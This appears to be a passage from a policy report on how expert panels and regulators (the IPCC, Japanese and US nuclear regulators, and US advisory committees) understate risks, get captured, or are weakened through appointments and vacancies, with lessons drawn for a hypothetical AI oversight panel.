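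Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of those reports, said both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought one reason was the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, the lead author of a 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. These are a few people's recollections, but they are direct evidence that some participants privately expected worse outcomes than the reports conveyed.

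Comparing forecasts with outcomes gives more mixed results. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice in 2007 fell well below the IPCC's worst case. However, temperatures rose about as fast as the models had predicted, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming and sea-level rise. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few projections to check. Several of the reviews they cite used overlapping data, so the reviews provide less independent support than their number suggests.

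A false alarm may damage public trust in scientists less than they fear. In 2007 the IPCC repeated a mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the error became a scandal in 2010. Târziu cites a survey of several polls that found no significant effect on Americans' trust in climate scientists.

### The ice sheet that was hard to forecast

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, sea level would rise by 3 to 6 metres over several centuries or longer. In 2001 the IPCC called a substantial rise from this source very unlikely before 2100. Over the next few years, observers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models had simulated, and many specialists reconsidered their views.

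According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC had at least four options for estimating sea-level rise in its 2007 report. It could use the existing models and warn readers about them, or present estimates from several simpler methods, which were mostly too new to have passed peer review. It could also publish a figure without faster ice flow and label it a probable lower bound. It chose the fourth option, which was to publish a figure that assumed the ice would keep flowing at roughly its current rate, and to explain the omission in a caveat. The published figure was a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The IPCC reported "no consensus" on Antarctica's long-term future.

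The lower-bound label would have changed only how people read the numbers. Several authors later said in interviews that they made the best decision possible with the evidence they had. They may be right, since no method available in 2007 was clearly reliable. But omitting a quantity because it is hard to estimate has much the same effect on readers as estimating it at zero.

Structured elicitation offers a way to put a number on such a quantity. Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked ice-sheet specialists for separate estimates and weighted them by Cooke's method. The median estimate was that the ice sheets alone would add 29 centimetres by 2100, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 84 centimetres. Bamber and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with 22 experts and calculated the total rise as well. Their high-emissions estimate can be set beside the IPCC's:

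| Estimate | Sea-level rise by about 2100 with high emissions | Chance that the range contains the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 (no speeding up of ice flow) | 0.26–0.59 m | 90% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2019 | 0.61–1.10 m | at least 66% |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 0.79–1.74 m | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | at least 66% |

The lower ends of the two 2019 ranges are within 20 centimetres of each other, but the upper end of the experts' range is 64 centimetres higher. The overlap mechanism would produce roughly this pattern. This isn't proof, because the experts were considering a somewhat hotter scenario and they may be wrong, which nobody will know until about 2100.

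The IPCC has also revised its judgment of the danger mostly upward. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, traces the level of warming at which IPCC authors judged the risk of large, abrupt events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, to be high. That level fell from about 5.5°C in the 2001 report to below 2°C in 2018. The paper attributes the changes in such judgments mainly to new research. Still, if the early judgments had given the worst cases their full weight, one would expect new research to be reassuring about as often as it was alarming. A few revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, though, because each report builds on the last.

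### The figures governments cut in 2014

As far as these accounts show, no government was involved in leaving out the Antarctic estimate, but governments were involved in the deletion from the 2014 summary on limiting emissions. The draft of that summary contained figures that grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, only a fixed list of developed countries had to cut emissions. Governments were negotiating its successor in 2014, so any new way of grouping countries could affect what each country would have to do.

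The written comments on the draft already showed the division. One commenter argued, in line with the position of developed countries, that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions since 1850. China's government objected that the draft ignored population and emphasised 2000 to 2010, a period whose trend depends heavily on its start and end years. Both points concern real features of the data, and each would help the side that made it.

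In the approval session, delegates and authors discussed the figures in a side group over three days but failed to agree. Four figures and all the related paragraphs were then deleted, and Hughes reports that even the references to the relevant parts of the full report were removed. Countries that opposed the income groups, including some developing countries with fast-growing economies, said openly that they feared others would use the summary in the treaty negotiations.

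The authors disagreed about what this meant. Robert Stavins, who had drafted a section on international cooperation that governments also cut heavily, complained in a letter to the IPCC's leaders that delegates had "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". Others published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. Three of the report's authors, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, stressed in the same journal that choosing how to present such data has political implications. Hulme likewise thinks such disputes can be read as governments defending their interests, or as a real disagreement about where science ends and politics begins.

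The second reading is somewhat persuasive, because no measurement can show whether income or treaty status is the right way to group countries. But governments could have shown the data grouped both ways. Instead, they deleted it, so readers of the summary saw neither grouping. The practical harm was probably modest, since the material remained in the full report and soon appeared in *Science*. An AI panel's underlying evidence would often be confidential, so outsiders might have nowhere else to find a finding removed from its public summary.

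### The case against understatement

*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the "least drama" thesis. The study used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. In all six assessments, the summaries for policymakers leaned toward the more severe end of the technical summaries behind them, emphasizing the higher figures while staying within the accepted scientific ranges.

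Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of how the IPCC uses extreme scenarios, argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that this refutes Brysse and colleagues. The effect he reports is fairly small, between 4% and 13% of the largest possible shift. On the study's scale, where +2 is the most severe, 13% is an average shift of about a quarter of a point.

The two studies measure different things. Galiani and colleagues compare a summary with the technical text behind it, while Brysse and colleagues compare projections with what later happened. A summary can emphasise the top of a range that is itself too low. The upward shift was largest in the 2007 assessment, the one that left out faster ice flow, and a summary that stressed 0.59 metres would still have omitted the main danger. The new study does count against the idea that line-by-line approval usually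 softens the science. Governments certainly soften particular lines: EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how large emitters and fossil fuel producers weakened the message of the 2023 summary. On average, however, the step from technical text to approved summary seems to have gone slightly the other way. (That step includes the authors' own drafting, so the study can't isolate what governments did.)

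Târziu attributes the IPCC's style to the difficulty of its task. Its authors have to check unreviewed research, combine work from dozens of disciplines and fill gaps in the published research. On this view, a cautious estimate may reflect how little anyone knew, as those who wrote the 2007 report said of Antarctica. This reasonably explains why the IPCC seeks consensus, but it doesn't contradict the claim that consensus hides extreme possibilities, a criticism Târziu repeats.

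Other critics say that consensus makes the IPCC overconfident. Hulme summarises the argument that a group that must protect its authority will agree too early and hide its doubts. He also cites an experiment in which similarly qualified experts drew different conclusions from the same data, which suggests that a single team's agreed answer can look more certain than it is. People who call the IPCC overconfident and people who call it timid may be describing the same mistake. If a range is given as 1 to 10 but should extend to 100, it understates the upper end and is also too narrow.

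### Keeping the extremes in view

In its 2021 report, the IPCC changed how it handles extreme outcomes by using "low-likelihood, high-impact" storylines, which describe how a very damaging outcome could come about without claiming that it is probable. The main sea-level range for high emissions still ended at about one metre, but the summary added that scientists understand ice sheets too poorly to rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100. The IPCC based this statement partly on the 2019 elicitation. Those who doubted the high figure could accept the statement because it didn't require them to call the outcome likely.

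The 2019 special report on land changed how authors agree on levels of risk. Earlier teams had discussed and decided the temperature at which a risk became moderate, high or very high, but had kept little record of how they decided. For the land report, eight authors from different fields and regions first built a shared database of more than 300 articles and agreed on what each level meant. Each author then gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the temperature, with reasons, as Zommers and colleagues describe. A second, anonymous round followed, as in the Delphi method. In the third round, the authors met with a facilitator and talked until they agreed.

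Discussion helped the authors clarify the question as well as compromise. A risk counted as very high only if people had little ability to adapt to it, and part of the disagreement came from different ideas of what adaptation included. The estimates moved closer together once the authors agreed on a definition.

Zommers and colleagues think the procedure may have reduced bias, but nobody has shown that its estimates are more accurate. The last round still required consensus, so the agreed range could leave out a minority's high estimate. But each author had written down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, so the organisers could compare the agreed range with the original spread and see what the discussion had removed.

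## What inquiries found about nuclear safety regulators

Unlike the IPCC, a nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down, which makes it more like an AI panel that could halt training. Two regulatory failures are unusually well documented because investigators could read internal files and question the people involved. Japanese regulators let the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant put off a safety review for years before a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order in 2001 to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, then let it run for seven more weeks with an undetected hole in its reactor vessel.

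### Capture without bribery

A Fukushima inquiry set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) traces this largely to the way Japan organised them. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a NISA official who ordered a long shutdown would have been working against his own ministry's policy. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines, had started out inside another agency that promoted the industry.

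The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. A milder form of the conflict between the two survived at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since one of its official goals in 2001 was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners.

Regulators also depend on the companies for data and expertise. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares the four main inquiries into the accident. One of these, by a private foundation, pointed out that Japan's power companies had far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies overseeing them, and that the ministries tended to train generalists. A regulator in that position can check the calculations a company submits but may not recognize when the company has left one out.

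Careers also link regulators to the industry. Retiring Japanese officials have often taken jobs in the industries they used to supervise, a custom known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". This can influence serving officials even if nobody promises them anything, because they know which of their former colleagues the companies hired.

Regulators can be afraid to admit that past approvals were wrong. If a regulator orders an existing plant to build a higher sea wall, it concedes that the old wall was too low, and people suing to close the plant can quote the order in court. The Diet commission found that regulators and power companies looked for compromises that kept up the appearance of regulation while existing reactors kept running. Japan had no back-fitting law, which would have required old plants to meet new standards. The industry and its regulators also avoided evacuation drills,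 which might have alarmed the public.

An AI panel could get into the same position. Suppose it clears a model and later adopts a better test, which both that model and its successor fail. The panel can't stop the successor without admitting that it was wrong about the first model.

The government and private companies shared responsibility for nuclear power, which gave each an excuse. According to International House of Japan (2026), the private inquiry criticised a system in which companies carried out national nuclear policy and could always reply that they had met the government's standards. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, made much the same defence after the accident.

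### The postponed warnings at Fukushima

Four of the plant's six reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, and TEPCO had prepared for tsunamis of about 6 metres. The 6-metre figure came from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002 and the government accepted. The same year, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast, including the stretch off Fukushima.

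According to the private inquiry, one of TEPCO's departments presented a simulation of a larger tsunami in 2006, and senior officials dismissed it as "academic". In 2008 the company made another estimate, using the headquarters' warning. The Yomiuri Shimbun (2011) reported that this estimate gave a possible height of more than 15 metres. (The tsunami that hit the plant in 2011 was 14 to 15 metres high.) TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineers' society to study whether the assumption behind the estimate was sound, and did not start building defences.

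NISA had a chance to intervene in June 2009, when an expert panel discussed TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety. Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a government research institute, told the panel about new evidence that a major tsunami, known as Jogan, had struck the same coast in 869. He asked why nobody had addressed it and called the omission unacceptable. NISA accepted the interim report anyway and left tsunamis for the final one. TEPCO was originally due to finish the final report that month, but Kurokawa and Ninomiya write that it decided internally to extend the deadline to January 2016 and that NISA tacitly consented.

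A TEPCO handout (2011) describes the company's survey for sediment left by the Jogan tsunami, which found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami that hit the Fukushima plant, a NISA official who had heard about the Jogan research called the company in. The agency learned of the 2008 estimate at that meeting, which lasted 30 or 40 minutes.

Most of these decisions are defensible individually. The 2008 estimate rested on an assumption that experts disputed, and asking specialists to check it was normal. But the plant kept running while they checked, so TEPCO had little reason to hurry, and NISA let its deadline slip by six and a half years. As far as these accounts show, nobody ever decided that a 15-metre wave was impossible, but the plant was no better protected than if someone had.

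### Four inquiries into one accident

Each inquiry began partly because people expected the others to be biased. For example, the opposition parties feared that a committee appointed by the prime minister would blame earlier governments, so they pushed for one chosen by the Diet.

| Inquiry | Members | What damaged the plant | Why it was unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 12, appointed by the prime minister | Most likely the tsunami | TEPCO and NISA prepared poorly; little on the ties between them |
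| Diet | 10 outside experts, chosen by lawmakers | The tsunami, and possibly the earthquake at Unit 1 | Collusion and regulatory capture |
| Private foundation | 7, chosen by the foundation | The tsunami; earthquake damage unlikely | A "safety myth", and weak regulators with overlapping duties |
| TEPCO | 8 employees, led by an executive | Only the tsunami | Nobody could have anticipated such a large wave |

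Lukner and Sakaki found that all four inquiries agreed the preparations had been inadequate, and that every inquiry except TEPCO's considered the accident preventable. After a public outcry, TEPCO gave up many of its claims in late 2012 and early 2013 and accepted the other inquiries' findings of negligence.

The disagreement about the earthquake matters for other plants because a sea wall doesn't protect against shaking. Investigators could not enter the most radioactive areas, so the Diet commission relied on indirect evidence. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), later concluded that flooding had disabled one of Unit 1's emergency power systems. The other three inquiries seem to have been right, at least on that point.

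The Diet commission was also blunter than the Cabinet's committee, calling the regulators "prisoners" of the power companies. The Cabinet's committee mentioned the myth that severe accidents could not happen in Japan, but didn't explain where it came from. The Diet commission could use parliament's powers to obtain documents and held most of its hearings in public, while the Cabinet's committee worked in private so that witnesses would speak freely. Either method might uncover things the other misses, and two inquiries are too few to show which works better.

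The inquiries shared sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed by the private foundation, which relied heavily on the Cabinet committee's interim report for its account of what happened inside the plant.

TEPCO appointed seven outside experts to verify its inquiry. Their chairman, Genki Yagawa, attended none of the hundreds of interviews and compared his committee to a private tutor with no authority over the company. He defended TEPCO's staff by saying "they are not the kind of people who lie". An AI company could easily set up a similar panel, which might look like independent review from outside.

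### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse, the cooling water contains boric acid, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel head, a steel lid about six inches thick. In 2001 inspectors found cracked nozzles at a plant in South Carolina. A crack around a nozzle could make it break off and shoot out, letting cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked owners of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a planned refuelling stop at the end of March.

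The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. In September, NRC staff judged that Davis-Besse met only one of the agency's five safety principles, and they later concluded that it probably did not meet that one either.

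On 21 November, NRC staff sent a draft shutdown order to the commissioners. At the end of the month they told FirstEnergy about it and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy replied the next day with an offer to stop by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. The new date was about halfway between the two sides' original dates, 47 days into a 90-day gap. That looks more like a compromise than the result of a calculation, although the date alone doesn't prove it.

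One NRC official called FirstEnergy's measures "window dressing", because lowering the temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit for seven weeks would hardly affect the cracks. Staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but they later learned that the company had planned to give the task to someone who already had other duties.

The agency also had a risk estimate, which it calculated in three steps:

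1. It put the chance of a nozzle failure that drained cooling water at 1 in 50 per year.
2. It multiplied this by a figure from FirstEnergy, a 1 in 370 chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core. The result was about 1 in 18,500 per year.
3. It converted this to about 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. (A simple proportion gives a somewhat higher figure, about 1 in 140,000.)

The annual figure was more than five times the level at which NRC guidance would normally rule out a change to a plant's licence. It also roughly equalled the plant's total estimated risk of core damage without the cracks. Under separate guidance for temporary changes, the seven-week figure was ten times too high. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was brief and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere, but they had not recorded this reasoning at the time.

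FirstEnergy shut down the reactor in mid-February 2002 and on 7 March found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid from a cracked nozzle had probably been corroding the steel for several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

### What the inspector general found, and the NRC's reply

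The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that the delay "was driven in large part" by a wish to save FirstEnergy money. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. When asked why 31 December was safer than 1 January, staff couldn't say, because they had chosen the date for practical reasons. The same objection applies to almost any cutoff, including a numerical threshold for AI.

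The NRC's chairman replied within ten days. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that safety came first, that the August request had always let owners argue for a later date, and that the expert staff had unanimously agreed there was no significant safety concern. The inspections then found nozzle cracks of the kind and size the staff had predicted. Nobody had known about the hole, and he thought it unfair to judge the staff by what they learned later. He conceded that they should have documented their reasons sooner.

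GAO examined whether cost had influenced the decision. The NRC denied that it had, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the denial. The NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision and took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation, so GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

The staff's unanimity also means less than Meserve suggests. GAO reports that some staff were worried, and that one official favoured a shutdown order because the data could not show that the risk was low enough. But when managers asked for concerns, nobody said the cracks were likely to be bad enough for a nozzle to break off. Someone who didn't know how bad the cracks were would have had nothing to say. If managers had asked who could show that the plant was safe, they might have treated the same uncertainty as a reason to shut it down.

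GAO called the demand for proof a "Catch-22" because the NRC wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown, but could get that proof only by shutting down the plant for an inspection. Meserve denied that the agency had required absolute proof. He said that it had to establish a leak only for an order based on a breach of the plant's technical rules, and that the draft order had a different basis.

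Meserve's complaint about hindsight is partly fair. The hole took years to form, so an inspection seven weeks earlier would have found much the same damage. The more serious failure was in the NRC's oversight during the preceding years. An NRC inspector at the plant saw rust and boric acid on the vessel head in 2000 but did not recognise what they meant. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

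But parts of the decision look poor even without hindsight. The risk estimate exceeded the NRC's own limits before anyone knew about the hole. GAO's consultants said that the staff should have considered corrosion, because French plants had already dealt with it and an internal NRC memo had described the danger in 1994. They also thought the estimate was of questionable value because it was so uncertain.

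### Judging decisions by how they turned out

The discovery that the nozzle cracks were small doesn't vindicate the NRC either, because when a risk is this small, a good outcome is almost no evidence that the decision was sound. Even if the true risk of core damage over the seven weeks was 1 in 2,000, or 100 times the agency's estimate, the plant would still have had a 99.95% chance of getting through them safely.

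NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. A sample of those decisions could have shown whether poor records and excessive risk estimates were normal or unique to Davis-Besse. Inquiries rarely take such samples, because they are prompted by a disaster or a near miss. They can show how a particular failure happened, but not how often the same habits lead to harm.

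Hindsight also makes it hard to say what people should have known. Two Japanese courts disagreed about how TEPCO's managers had responded to the same 2008 tsunami estimate. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act on the tsunami warnings. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling because it did not consider the warnings solid enough to have required the executives to stop the plant.

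Comparing Fukushima with plants that survived would help. A tsunami of about the same height hit the Onagawa plant, farther up the coast, and did little damage. The Diet commission was the only one of the four inquiries to look at Onagawa, and did so briefly. It attributed the plant's survival to "lucky coincidence", which seems too dismissive, since Onagawa's owner had built it on ground almost 15 metres above the sea.

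American regulators had known for more than two decades that the alloy in the nozzles could crack, but thought the problem developed too slowly to be urgent. France required far more thorough inspections. Japan replaced the vessel heads it considered most at risk before anyone had found a crack in them, according to GAO. The Japanese system did too little about tsunamis but was more careful about nozzles than the American one. Capture may affect some decisions much more than others, perhaps depending on what the safer choice would cost or whether it would discredit an earlier approval.

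### Outside reviewers and formal dissent

In the United States, an outside committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, checks the regulator's technical judgment. In 1956 it told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was not enough information to be sure the Fermi reactor would be safe at its planned site near Detroit. The commission kept the letter from the public and allowed construction to begin. The next year Congress made the committee permanent and required it to review power reactor licence applications and publish its reports.

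The committee has up to 15 members, mostly part-time specialists, who serve four-year terms and choose their own chair. Members who disagree can add their own comments to its letters. The regulator appoints the members and can reject their advice, but it can't abolish the committee or hide its reports on licences.

Part of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Little radiation escaped. The accident gives some support to the committee's caution, but not to any specific prediction, because the committee had mainly complained that too little was known. By law, the committee must review licence applications, but the NRC could postpone the Davis-Besse inspection without consulting it. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to narrow the committee's work further.

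An NRC employee who disagrees with a decision can also file a formal "differing professional opinion". A small panel of people who were not involved in the decision reviews it, and the employee can suggest one of the panel's members. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. This process at least forces the agency to answer the objection in writing.

In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the agency's process for staff dissent to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The review panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. He may have been wrong, and no large earthquake has tested either view. He got a hearing and a reasoned reply, but the agency was judging a complaint about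 itself, and the plant ran throughout. A similar process for an AI panel would be better at preserving a record of dissent than at protecting the public from the panel's mistakes.

### Japan's regulator since 2012

Japan replaced both of its old regulators in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is part of the environment ministry instead of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Since July 2013 the law has required existing plants to meet new safety standards.

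Kurokawa and Ninomiya considered these changes largely cosmetic. In 2018 they wrote that the NRA lacked independence and transparency and that the Diet had hardly monitored it. They cited a 2016 International Atomic Energy Agency review whose leader said that Japanese inspectors needed the freedom to go anywhere in a plant at any time. Kurokawa had led the inquiry whose recommendations he thought the government was neglecting, so he was well informed but not neutral. In 2020 Japan introduced an inspection system that gave inspectors freer access.

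The NRA's later decisions make it hard to call the reforms cosmetic. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from loading fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant for more than two years because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the new standards. It has also approved many restarts. Fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of 2024, and one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's first since the accident, followed in January 2026.

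The Tsuruga review took about nine years, longer than the delay TEPCO gave itself in 2009. But the Tsuruga reactor stayed off throughout, so the slow review cost its owner money without exposing anyone to an earthquake at a running plant. Fukushima had kept running while experts studied the tsunami risk. Keeping reactors off by default during a review probably did as much for safety as any change in the regulator's character.

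The NRA still depends on the companies' data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly when it applied to restart its Hamaoka plant. The NRA had examined the application for years before a tip-off alerted it to the problem, and it then halted its review.

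## Who appoints the experts and who can dismiss them

Governments can replace a captured regulator, as Japan did in 2012, but they can also use their power over appointments to get rid of unwelcome advice. They can choose agreeable members, remove awkward ones, or leave seats empty. Without changing the membership, they can narrow what a body may examine or stop calling its meetings. Leaving seats empty can silence a panel as effectively as dismissing its members, but it draws less news coverage and nobody has to justify it.

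Most of the well-documented cases are American and recent, and people noticed them because somebody objected. They show how each method works, but not how often governments use it.

### What three seats can do

Changing a few seats is enough to make a panel unreliable. In the voting models, nine experts judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, so a simple majority detects 90% of real crossings. If an official gives three of the seats to people who will vote "not crossed" whatever the evidence, a majority still takes five votes, and five of the six remaining members have to recognise a crossing. The panel then detects only 42% of real crossings. Leaving the three seats empty has the same effect if the rules still require five votes.

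| Panel of nine | Detection rate, five votes needed | False-alarm rate, five votes needed | Detection rate, four votes needed | False-alarm rate, four votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent members | 90% | 10% | 97% | 27% |
| Three seats empty, or always "not crossed" | 42% | 1% | 74% | 7% |
| Three members always "crossed" | 99% | 58% | 99.9% | 88% |

No voting rule protects against both an official who packs the panel to raise alarms and one who packs it to prevent them. Requiring only four votes limits the damage from empty seats and from members who never raise the alarm. But if an official has packed the panel with members who always raise it, a single mistaken vote from the other six is enough to cause a false alarm.

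### A chair, a commissioner and a whole committee

The atmospheric scientist Robert Watson became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The following year the US government declined to renominate him and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Governments elected Pachauri in April 2002 by 76 votes to 49.

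The memo makes the company's motive clear, but it doesn't explain why 76 governments voted as they did. Many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world. The change of chair also did not obviously soften the science. The 2007 report, produced under Pachauri, expressed more confidence than its predecessor that humans were causing most of the warming. It left out faster ice flow, but apparently because of its authors' own caution.

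President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, years before his term ended, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". One vacancy on a five-member commission might not change any decision, but the other commissioners learned that they could lose their jobs too.

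That same month Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist before he took office, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Its recommendations affect insurance coverage, and it decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children.

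Medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, temporarily blocked 13 of Kennedy's 15 appointments, according to Reason's *Federal judge blocks RFK Jr.'s arbitrary changes to childhood vaccine policy* (2026). The order also set aside the new committee's votes, including one that weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy found some of Kennedy's choices "distinctly unqualified" and the committee unbalanced, contrary to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* (2026) quotes his finding that Kennedy had skipped the "rigorous screening" that earlier members went through.

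The law on advisory committees therefore gave some protection against bad appointments. It gave much less against dismissal, since the order did not bring back the 17 former members. ACIP lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, and had not met again by early October. *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill* (Stobbe, 2026) describes a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults and won FDA approval but had no CDC recommendation. The standstill also hurt people who wanted fewer vaccinations, because public discussion of whether children could safely have fewer shots had dwindled.

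In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), the government's lawyers wrote that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They argued in October that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the court might block his next choices as well. Chief Judge David Barron of the appeals court said the judge's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. But the administration did not appeal the part of the ruling that set aside the committee's votes, so it could win the appeal without restoring those votes.

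IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), published by a medical society that is one of the plaintiffs, reports that the health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December. By then ACIP will have been inactive for more than nine months. Meanwhile, professional societies have published their own vaccine advice, which Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one".

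### Seats that nobody fills

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has lost most of its power without anyone dismissing a member. It checks safety at the sites where the US Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The energy secretary can reject its formal recommendations but must answer them publicly.

The law calls for five members and a quorum of three. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the board has not had all five since before the Covid-19 pandemic. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers, one of the two remaining members, finished his second term in October 2025. That left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027.

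The board might have kept more members if they could have stayed on until successors arrived. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that a law passed for the 2020 fiscal year prevented this in most cases. Such a limit stops a president from keeping a favoured member indefinitely, but it also lets a president or Senate empty the board by not nominating or confirming replacements.

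The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can offer little more than nonbinding advice after a year without a quorum, the Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025. The board reached that point in January 2026. In August it still had only one member, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) on nuclear-news, a campaigners' blog that blames both Democratic and Republican administrations for the vacancies. The staff can still inspect and write reports. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions a staff report from October 2025 on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

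Even that work depends on access. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reports that the board's chair wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026 to complain that the board could no longer get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, or operational databases. It would be hard to prove that the vacancies caused this, but a department has less reason to cooperate with a board that cannot issue a formal recommendation.

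If a developer could keep training an AI unless the panel objected, vacancies on the panel would favour the developer. An official who wanted a lenient result could delay appointments instead of choosing lenient experts.

### Smaller remits and fewer meetings

An executive order of May 2025 left the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in place but directed the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. It also required the committee to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". This is reasonable in that a committee that re-examines familiar reactor designs has less time for unfamiliar ones. But somebody has to decide what counts as novel, and at Davis-Besse the danger came from corrosion in an ordinary reactor. The order could reduce the committee's work but not end it, because the law requires its licence reviews.

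ACIP had less protection. In June 2026, while the committee could not meet, a new charter narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, described the change at the conference that IDSA Reporter covered. If the committee meets again with well-qualified members, they may have less to decide.

The FDA can usually choose whether to call a committee at all, so it does not need to change a charter. Committee meetings were already becoming rarer before 2025. Since then the agency has also held "expert panels", which are one-day discussions with guests it chooses. The panels take no formal vote, and the FDA does not treat them as advisory committees, which must be balanced and screen their members for conflicts of interest.

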